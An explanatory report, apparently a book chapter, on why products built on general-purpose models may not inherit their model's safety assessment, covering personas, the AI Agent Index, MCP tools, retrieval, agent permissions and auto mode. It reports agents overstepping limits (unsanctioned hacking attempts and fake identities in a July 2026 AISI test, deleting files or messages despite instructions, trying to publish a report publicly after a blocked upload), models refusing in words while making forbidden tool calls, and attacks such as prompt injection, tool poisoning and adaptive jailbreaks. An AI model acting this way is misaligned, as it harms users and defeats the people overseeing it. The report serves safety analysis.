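A product can also depart from what its model's safety assessment assumed when its users are ordinary adults. In December 2023, a visitor to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, told its chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to describe every reply as a legally binding offer. The visitor then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. The dealership did not honor the deal. Fullpath, which supplies software to car dealers, had built the chatbot on ChatGPT, so two companies stood between OpenAI and the customer.

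Playing along with this joke would have been good behavior on ChatGPT, where the user sets the task and nobody else has anything to lose, but the dealer's chatbot was supposed to represent the seller. Tests for dangerous or hateful content would not catch the mistake, because agreeing to sell a car is neither dangerous nor hateful. Fullpath or the dealership would have had to test whether customers could talk the chatbot into promises the business didn't want to make.

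### How far a prompt or persona changes the answers

Experiments can isolate the effect of the system prompt by keeping the model and the questions the same, whereas finished products differ in too many other ways. In Anthropic's tests, for instance, conversations about self-harm went much better with the claude.ai prompt than without it.

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) tested many models on 100 prompts that a model should clearly refuse, on subjects such as self-harm, fraud and child abuse. Most of the models gave unsafe answers to more than 20% of the prompts. Adding a system prompt that stressed safety made unsafe answers much less common but did not eliminate them.

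A persona can also make a model's answers more toxic. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) used the system prompt to make the model behind ChatGPT speak as various people, and had software score how rude or hateful its answers were. Some personas, such as the boxer Muhammad Ali, made the answers up to six times as toxic. Developers have trained their models a great deal since 2023, so the size of the effect is out of date, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a persona changes only the tone.

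Because a toy's persona is friendly, attachment is a bigger worry than rudeness. Kumma introduces itself as the child's "best AI friend", and Miko's maker says it built the robot to be a new best friend. When a tester asked Miko 3 how it would feel if the tester left, it replied that it would be very sad. When another tester said they wanted to play with friends, it started a music video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether Miko's designers intended this behavior. A toy company could find out in an afternoon how much of it comes from the persona by running the same model with and without the instruction to be a best friend.

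### The AI Agent Index

Toys are a small part of the market for products built on general-purpose models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines how well companies document agents, a more powerful kind of product. It covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, and able to make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a broad goal. Each also had to attract a lot of public interest or come from an important company. Twelve are chat products, five are browser agents, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work.

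Nearly all of these products run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The main exceptions are products from Chinese companies, which use their own models. A flaw in one family could therefore affect many products, but evaluators can also cover much of the market's underlying technology by studying a few models closely.

The researchers used documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations to fill in 45 fields about each agent, eight of them on safety. At least one other person checked every entry. Across all the agents, 135 of the 240 safety fields had no public information. The share missing was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One of the paper's case studies lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having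 a dedicated card, so the count depends on what qualifies.

A company may have run tests even if its field is empty. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents or see internal documents. They wrote "None found" where they found nothing, and "None" only where they confirmed that nothing existed. They read sources in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed some in other languages. They recorded information about the agent rather than the model underneath, so a thorough system card for GPT would not fill the gaps for a product built on it. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

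The figures do set a minimum. Five of the 30 agents came with published results from internal safety tests, so at least a sixth had been through such tests. If t is the share of agents that companies test, and a is the share of tested agents whose results they publish, then

t × a = 5/30

If companies published results every time they tested, the testing rate t would be 17%. If they published only a third of the time, it would be 50%. The Index doesn't show which is the case, and a customer deciding whether to buy one of the agents can't tell either. The entries describe the situation on December 31, 2025, and companies may have published more since.

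HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build sales and customer service agents, shows what companies tend to publish instead. It runs on OpenAI models and has certificates for data security and privacy. HubSpot also reports that an outside firm tried to break into the system, but gives no method or results. These checks are useful for a business worried about leaked customer records, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent will give a customer bad advice. HubSpot can't anticipate every way businesses will use the platform, and those businesses have no way to examine the model.

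### What suppliers have to tell downstream developers

Usage policies mostly set rules for downstream developers. Google's terms for the Gemini API, for example, forbid its use in services aimed at or likely to attract people under 18. A policy can forbid a toy company from showing a child sexual content, but it doesn't show how often the model will produce it after 40 minutes of conversation.

The EU's AI Act addresses this lack of information by requiring suppliers of general-purpose models to give downstream developers documentation that lets them understand what the model can and can't do. Companies that voluntarily sign the transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice do this by filling in a standard form and passing on the relevant parts. These cover the model's intended uses, the kinds of system it is suitable for, the usage policy, technical requirements, and the type and origin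 of the training data. Downstream developers can also request other information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for their own products, and the supplier normally has 14 days to answer.

The form would help a toy company find out whether its supplier had young children in mind. It would not routinely include safety test results, which the Code covers in its chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Under it, companies send their reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A toy company could still ask how the model behaves with a five-year-old, but a supplier that has never tested this won't be able to answer within 14 days.

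The transparency chapter also covers disclosure only from the supplier to the toy company. It doesn't require the toy company to tell the supplier who will use the product, what persona the model will have or how long conversations will last. The supplier needs those facts to judge whether its own assessment applies.

### Can a product inherit its model's safety assessment?

There are good practical reasons to let companies rely on existing tests of the models they build into their products. A company that puts a model in a teddy bear can't afford experts in biological weapons, and it would be wasteful for thousands of companies to repeat the same tests on the same few models. The supplier also knows the model better than any of these companies do.

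A model's safety claim applies to a product only if every assumption behind the claim is also true of the product. If there are eight assumptions, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding in a new product, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. These numbers are invented for illustration. In a children's toy, some of the assumptions are certain to fail.

As with the clinic's appointment assistant, a finding that the model is too weak to help with biological weapons still applies to a teddy bear built on the model, but scores measured with another system prompt don't. The supplier's classifiers still protect the product if they run on API traffic, but only against the content they are built to detect, which probably doesn't include answers about where kitchen knives are usually kept. Results that depend on age prediction don't apply, because the toy has no account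 history for the software to examine.

Staufer and colleagues warn that documentation covering only the model may falsely reassure regulators and buyers, because an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. The warning also applies to simpler products. Kumma could only talk, but the change of audience alone made GPT-4o's ordinary knowledge unsuitable.

A downstream developer could more defensibly rely on a supplier's safety assessment if the supplier published its assumptions alongside its results and the developer tested whatever differed in its own product. For Kumma, FoloToy would have had to talk to the bear as a small child would, for an hour at a time, through its own microphone, and with every model the owner could select. PIRG did much of this with a bear that anyone could buy for $99, so FoloToy could have done it before shipping the first one.

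## What do new tools change about the risk from the same model?

A model with tools can send an email, spend money or delete a file. Kumma, the teddy bear, could give a child bad advice but couldn't do any of these things. A company can connect tools to a model long after the developer finishes its safety assessment.

### How a tool call works

A language model produces only text. A tool call is an instruction the model writes in a fixed format, which other software reads and carries out. For example, when a patient asks a clinic's appointment assistant to move a visit from Tuesday to Friday, the model writes the instruction and other software changes the booking.

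1. The application sends the model the patient's message and a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool needs. A tool for moving appointments might need a patient number and a new time.
2. The model writes a call that names the tool and fills in the inputs.
3. The application reads the call. Depending on its settings, it runs the tool, asks a person first or blocks the call.
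4. The tool changes the calendar and returns a confirmation or an error message, which the application adds to the text in front of the model.
5. The model makes another call or answers the patient.

The model has no direct access to the calendar. Whether a mistaken call has any effect depends on the application, and the model relies on someone else's description of a tool to know what it does.

### The Model Context Protocol

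Developers used to write a separate connector for each combination of application and service, so connecting 10 applications to 50 services could take 500 connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that each application and each service implements once, which reduces the total to 60 implementations.

A service offers its tools through an MCP server, a small program that can run on the user's computer or elsewhere. When an application connects, it requests a list of the server's tools, with their descriptions and input formats, and passes the list to the model. If the model calls a tool, the application forwards the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. The model can therefore use a tool that somebody published the same day, on a server the model's developer has never seen.

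Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. MCP's maintainers finished a major revision of the standard in July 2026.

Maintaining the MCP standard is separate from checking the servers that use it. Anyone can publish a server on a code-sharing site such as GitHub, and others can install it without waiting for a review. Some applications, such as claude.ai, also offer a shorter list of connectors that the company behind the application has checked. The standard now has security requirements for how applications log in to servers, but a secure login doesn't show that the server's owner is honest. In May 2026, the US National Security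 Agency reported that MCP had spread faster than its security model had developed.

The software that connects a model to its tools can also have flaws. In July 2025, the security firm JFrog disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that links applications to remote servers. The flaw could have let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer. Testing the model would not have found it, because the flaw was in the connecting program. A later version fixed it.

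### Which tools developers install

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers to learn what agents can do in practice. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found 73,338 possible servers on GitHub and Smithery, an online registry of servers. Stein then removed duplicates, GitHub projects that nobody had starred, and entries that weren't servers or didn't clearly describe their tools, which left 19,388 servers.

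Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools into three types. Human experts agreed with its choice for 81% of the tools they checked. The table covers November 2024 to February 2026.

| Type of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: reads data | Searching the internet | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning: analyzes data or ideas | Working through a biomedical question | 13% | 3% |
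| Action: changes something outside the model | Sending cryptocurrency | 36% | 65% |

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. These are hard to assess because, unlike a tool that only transfers one cryptocurrency, they have no fixed use. An agent with a browser can do almost anything a person can do on a website.

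Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files. Stein found few action tools for high-stakes occupations. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorize prescriptions. The main exception was finance, where the number of public servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

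The census covers only public tools, so it leaves out those that companies build for their own use. Download figures were available for only 3,854 of the servers, and they count installations, not tool calls. They also miss remote servers that nobody needs to download, and they overrepresent programmers. On Smithery, which counts uses differently, IT tools made up about 80% of use instead of 90%.

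Stein also counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a browser server has 20 tools for clicking and typing and five for reading, each installation adds 20 to the action total and five to the perception total, even if the agent only reads pages. The 65% therefore describes what agents could do after an installation, and they may have acted much less often. The action share of downloads also rose among tools from registered companies, from 21% to 71%, so the rise wasn't limited to hobby projects.

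### Tools make the same model more capable

A model that fails at a task may succeed once it has a suitable tool. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested this on 361 computer tasks, such as copying a column into a new spreadsheet. The models could only click and type on the screen in one condition, but could also call MCP tools from a set of 158 in the other. Installing an extension in a code editor took at least four steps on the screen but only one with a tool.

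| Model | Steps allowed | Tasks completed, screen only | Tasks completed, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 15 | 8.3% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 7.4% | 20.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15 | 30.2% | 35.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50 | 40.1% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 50 | 13.9% | 14.8% |

The tools seem to have caused the gains. On tasks where reviewers had judged that a tool would save effort, o3's score rose from 8.5% to 25.4%, while on the other tasks it rose only from 7.8% to 9.1%.

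Adding tools can also lower the score. The application normally showed the model only the tools relevant to the program it was using. When it showed Gemini all 158, the score fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. Listing the same tools in random instead of alphabetical order also changed the score, to 22.7%. The effect of a new tool therefore depends on which other tools are present, and developers can't test every combination, since 158 tools form 12,403 pairs alone.

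The scores come from 2025 models doing harmless office work, so they are out of date and don't directly measure dangerous abilities. But they illustrate how new tools can undermine an inability argument. If a safety case had assumed that o3 would complete no more than 15% of some set of tasks, a test without tools would have confirmed the assumption, even though o3 might have exceeded 15% with tools.

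### A bad answer becomes an action

Stein argues that an agent's tendency to misbehave comes from the underlying model, and that the agent's tools determine whether this tendency leads to harmful actions. In the formula q × u × s, tools raise u, the chance that a bad output takes effect, and s, the severity of the result.

Tools can also raise q, the chance of a bad output, because a model that refuses a request in words may still carry it out with a tool. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matched requests in finance, health care, education and law, with and without tools. Qwen3-14B made an unsafe tool call on 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat. The rate was 29% for Mistral 7B, 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B and 10% for Command R 7B.

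Besides adding tools, the tool condition changed the requests to name the tools to use, which may have encouraged the models to act. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean good judgment. Adding safety reminders to a neutral system prompt helped some models much more than others. Gemma's rate fell from 25% to 3%, while Qwen's fell from 63% to 39%.

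Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. Earlier research had linked refusal to a particular pattern of internal activity. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five, a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls moderately well. But when the researchers restored the pattern to its level in chat, most of the models still made most of the unsafe calls, so the weaker pattern is only part of the explanation. When unsafe calls did disappear, the models mostly made no call at all instead of a safer one.

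More capable models can also refuse a request and still act on it in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models with simulated tools, mostly using prompts designed to get around safety training. With a neutral system prompt, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden tool call and then refused in its final answer in 21% of runs, compared with 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every run included tools, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have behaved better without them. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested open models with a search tool. A third of the searches they made for harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn.

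A test that grades only the final answer would pass an agent that takes an action it shouldn't and then declines the request. Some of these actions do more harm than others. If the agent opens a patient's record and then declines to share it, it has seen something it shouldn't have, but the information may go no further. If it sends a payment before declining, the harm is already done.

Software outside the model can stop some of this. In some runs, Cartagena and Teixeira had a program block forbidden calls and remove personal data from the tools' results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the program, but all six leaked less personal data in their answers. If a product relies on such a program, its safety claim has to include the assumption that every newly connected tool goes through it.

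### Tools bring in text from strangers

Emails and web pages can carry prompt injections, so even a tool that only reads can add a risk. Tool descriptions can carry them too. In April 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs described "tool poisoning", in which a server's owner hides instructions in a tool's description. The model receives the whole description, but the user may see only a simplified version. A tool that appears to do arithmetic could contain text that changes how the model handles the user's files. Because the model reads all the descriptions together, a malicious one can also change how the model uses tools from other servers, even if those tools were safe when tested separately.

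Approving a tool once doesn't fully protect users, because the server can send a different description the next time an application connects. An application can keep a copy of the approved description and ask the user again if it changes. But if the server runs on someone else's computer, its owner can also change what the tool does without changing the description, and the application may have no way to notice.

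### The same model with and without retrieval

Text added to a model's input can make the model less safe even if nobody meant it to. Many products use retrieval, in which software looks up documents or web pages and adds them to the input. Retrieval tends to make answers more accurate, but *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven models with and without it and found that it can make them less safe. Even a safe model with safe documents sometimes gave unsafe answers.

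In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how often five models refused harmful or biased requests. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of the time by itself and 85% with access to Wikipedia. With web access, it refused 85% or 89% of the time, depending on the agent software. Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, dropped from 96% to 55% with one of the web agents. Yu and colleagues concluded that the drop depended little on what the model had retrieved.

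Later experiments suggest that the content does matter. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, paired 320 harmful requests with real web pages and tested eight open models. Without a page, 28.7% of the answers were harmful, compared with 47.1% when the model fetched a page on the same subject. The table gives the average harmfulness score, from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance.

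| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.80 |
| A fetched page on another subject | 1.72 |
| A fetched page that argued or warned against the behavior | 2.25 |
| Relevant pages of all kinds, pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Relevant pages of all kinds, fetched with a tool | 2.66 |

Differences in the requests' wording can't explain the increase in the score. Only the requests that came with a page told the model to open a link and base its answer on it, but the off-topic pages came with the same wording and didn't raise the score. Pasting in the relevant text produced more than three quarters of the increase, and fetching it with a tool added the rest.

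The harmful details in the model's answers often weren't on the page it had read. One model refused to write a bomb threat until it read a page about evacuation procedures for fire wardens, and then wrote a detailed one. Nawal and colleagues think that a relevant page activates related knowledge already in the model. If so, checking the documents for dangerous content won't be enough to prevent harmful answers.

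The effect was much smaller in most of the closed models tested. Pages that warned against the behavior raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, although Gemini 2.5 Flash rose by 0.61. These models are now old, and an average for small open models is a poor guide to current commercial products.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) got more mixed results in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They asked five open models harmful questions and gave them Wikipedia articles that contained the answer, covered the subject without giving the answer, or were unrelated. All five models gave the most harmful answers when an article contained the answer. When the articles only covered the subject, three models were about as safe as they had been without documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and Qwen 2.5 was clearly less safe.

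All five models were safest when given unrelated articles. This shows that not every long text weakens a model's safeguards, but it doesn't show that the models had become more careful. A model may report that it can't find the answer in the documents, which looks like a refusal in the results. The same model could give a harmful answer once somebody adds a relevant document.

A company that connects a chatbot to its own files can't assume that the model supplier's refusal rates will still apply, or that they will get worse. Vacation policies probably make little difference, but a chemical supplier's product library could make more, even if every document in it is about safety.

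### Scientific agents built on 2026 models

More recent models have the same problem in some agents. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested each of four GPT models by itself and inside five scientific agents, using 50 requests to make a chemical compound more harmful. The agents added instructions, tools and steps but did not change the models' weights.

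When the researchers asked directly, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 2% of requests by itself, 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. They tried each request three times and counted it if any answer was harmful. They also ran an adaptive attack, in which a program keeps rewording a request based on the model's earlier answers. This succeeded on 56% of requests against GPT-5.2 by itself and on 2% against GPT-6-Luna, the newest model in the study. The table shows how many percentage points each agent added or removed.

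| Agent | GPT-5.2, direct request | GPT-6-Luna, direct request | GPT-5.2, adaptive attack | GPT-6-Luna, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | −2 | −20 | +22 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | 0 | +20 | +24 |
| Biomni | +22 | 0 | +20 | +26 |
| STELLA | 0 | −2 | +6 | +28 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | 0 | +2 | +6 |

Each of the 50 requests is worth two percentage points, so the smallest differences mean little. None of the five agents made GPT-6-Luna more likely to comply with a direct request, but the adaptive attack succeeded more often in all of them, reaching 30% in STELLA. A developer who tested only direct requests would have concluded that the model's safeguards still worked.

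The agents differ from the bare model in so many ways that Lee, Sriram and Erichson can't tell whether the tools, the instructions or the repeated steps caused the changes. GPT-5.5 judged the answers, and no chemist checked whether the proposed reactions would work. The researchers also ran the adaptive attack only once because of its cost. Even so, the differences between agents are large, and they recommend retesting the complete agent whenever its model, instructions, tools or coordinating software changes.

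### The July 2026 test

On July 28, 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times to test several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the internet, for a total of 19 such actions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the actions included attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project and the creation of fake online identities.

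The agents could reach these targets because the testers had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that this access was deliberate for its model Claude Mythos 5, which also ran without its cyber safeguards. According to Axios, nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. On a closed network, an agent could have written the same malicious code but could not have sent it to a real project.

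The developer who received the code rejected it, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI also said the conditions didn't reflect how customers use Mythos 5. The ten runs can't be used to estimate how often the model would do this in a product, or how much the internet access alone contributed, since the safeguards were off too.

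Testers can also be wrong about what access a model has. Anthropic found four other incidents in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A description of the test setup would not have revealed that this assumption was wrong. iTnews reports that, for future tests, AISI is building real-time monitoring and finer controls on which parts of a network an agent can reach.

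## What happens when people let agents act with less supervision?

In AISI's cybersecurity test, the testers chose to give the agents internet access. In ordinary use, the person or company running an agent makes such choices by setting the agent's permissions. A user can change these permissions in seconds without changing the model or its tools.

### How an agent's permissions work

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent usually runs on the programmer's computer, under their account, so unless something restricts it, it can open or delete any file they can. For each of five settings, the table lists an assumption of use that fails when the user loosens that setting.

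| Setting | Strict | Loose | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account access | A separate account for the task | The user's own account and passwords | A mistake can't spread beyond the task |
| Files and network | One project folder, no internet | The whole disk and the internet | The agent can't read private files or send them anywhere |
| Approval prompts | Before every command | Before some commands | A person sees every risky command before it runs |
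| Automatic approval | Off | A rule or a classifier decides | A person judges whether the command is safe |
| Delegation | One agent | Helper agents with their own permissions | The user knows what every agent is doing |

A sandbox, an isolated area for running commands, can enforce limits on an agent's access to files and networks. Users can automate approval by clicking "don't ask again" for one type of command, switching off approval prompts altogether, or letting a classifier decide. Delegating work to helper agents adds more actions to check, because they can work at the same time. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, notes that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

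The same model would work under different supervision depending on the product, because default settings differ. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared six coding agents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. By default, Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent edit project files without asking, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked first. Codex and Cursor ran commands in a sandbox by default, OpenCode had no sandbox, and the other three made it optional.

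A company can also change the default after release. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code used to ask the user before running any command or changing any file. In March, the company added an optional auto mode, in which a classifier approves each action instead of the user. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on most individual and team plans would use auto mode from August 14, and in October it extended this default to most Claude apps. The change therefore applied even to users who never opened the settings.

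Permission settings can greatly change a model's test results. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, hidden instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts when the model had full access in Codex, but in 5.83% when Codex's automatic reviewer checked its actions. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer, so the second figure may be out of date. The latest Claude models resisted almost every attack even with approval prompts switched off, so it is hard to tell from their perfect score in auto mode how much auto mode helped.

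### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

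In late September 2025, one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, and it then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout. The increase in the longest turns was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models fully explain it. Some of it probably came from people giving the same model longer tasks and more freedom, which is context drift.

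The comparison by experience covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by early 2026 was an exceptionally heavy user. Those who distrusted the agent and gave up appear only among the newer users. The rise from 20% to 40% therefore reflects both people changing their habits and cautious people leaving.

Anthropic also looked at a million tool calls from other companies' software. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes marked human involvement where there was none.

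### Are people careless, or supervising differently?

Anthropic argues that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, which would explain why automatic approvals and user interruptions rise together. Independent research partly supports this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of surveyed developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when necessary. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in which developers actively managed the agent throughout. Many users also want the agent to interrupt them less often. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred it to check in at milestones.

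Other developers, in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. People may therefore keep approving an agent's actions because they are tired or facing a deadline, rather than because they trust it more.

Both accounts can be true of the same person, because people mostly step in to correct the work. Someone can follow an agent's work closely and still overlook a command that uploads a password. In Claude Code, people most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is preventing damage. The developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* likewise intervened mainly when the agent strayed from the task's purpose, scope or direction.

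People also need time to step in. They can interrupt an agent that spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, but they may not be able to stop it from deleting a folder, which can take less than a second. A safety case that relies on human supervision should therefore specify whether a person sees an action before it happens or only afterward.

### Do people read what they approve?

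Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful reader would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. They do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, although they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

To test whether people notice danger, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not risking their own files, so programmers working on their own projects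 might refuse more often.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six of the 116 it let through, so asking a person to check everything the classifier allowed would have stopped very few of them. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval, but notes that it still misses 11% of dangerous commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates of harm in ordinary use.

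People without a software background also approve too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel, each using one of three permission designs. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the person had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading private messages.

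| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews actions and asks about some | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Person sets rules in advance | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

In the second design, the model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but users approved 46% of them. In the third, people could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They felt about as much in control as the other participants.

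Some people may have been happy to get travel insurance, so these approvals weren't all mistakes. Yan also added extra participants to the third group alone, which weakens the random assignment. The difference between the second and third groups was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. But participants who were asked to approve each action refused 60% of these fairly mild actions, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants read only 18 descriptions, all in everyday language, which may explain some of the difference.

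Even a clear description of an action may not be enough for the user to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed may not be in the action itself. For example, a request to send a spreadsheet to a supplier looks routine unless the user knows that the agent added salary data to it ten steps earlier.

### When broad permissions led to damage

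Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing file access or of flaws that would let them do so. They identified the model as a cause in 168 reports, the harness (the software that carries out its tool calls) in 218 and the user's review in 105. Many reports had more than one cause. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack could not be fully undone. People rarely report an agent that worked normally, so these figures can't show how often agents do damage.

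In one report, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The model chose the wrong files, but the user had also left it free to delete anything. The product contributed too, because its protection blocked a legitimate job and the easy way around that was to switch it off.

Telling a model what not to do is less reliable than restricting its permissions. Yan describes a safety researcher who let an open-source agent work in her real inbox and told it to "confirm before acting." It began deleting messages anyway and did not stop when she told it to. The model failed to follow its instructions, but the setup also relied on those instructions to limit an agent that could delete messages. If the software had required her approval for deletions, it could have blocked them whatever the model did. Better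 models would not fully solve this problem, because the instruction may be missing from the text they receive. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, software had removed the user's instruction from that text when it shortened a long session.

The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 involved a different failure. According to the company's report, summarized in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), attackers posing as recruiters persuaded an engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. On October 20, they used the engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of systems belonging to two developers who worked on Binance's wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorizes transfers.

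The model may have worked exactly as Binance intended. The company had given an AI tool to its staff, and the assumption that only staff would control it failed. Constantin doesn't describe the tool's permissions, so it is unclear whether narrower ones would have stopped the attackers. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attack also relied on an overly broad deployment permission. Segal said this step and the other conventional ones needed no AI. The theft is therefore good evidence that an internal agent can become part of an attack, but weak evidence that the agent's own permissions caused the loss.

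### What narrower permissions cost

One remedy is to give the agent only the access it needs for its task, but this is difficult with coding agents because a general command can do so many things. Blocking the usual command for deleting files doesn't stop an agent from deleting them with a short Python program. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a general command bypassed a restriction on one of the agent's built-in tools. According to Anthropic, 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code allowed every command as of June 2026, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that were nearly as permissive.

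An agent can also do something unwanted without breaking any rule. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the permitted folder but did more than they were asked. When an agent can't do something one way, it often looks for another. At Anthropic, after Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and auto mode blocked it.

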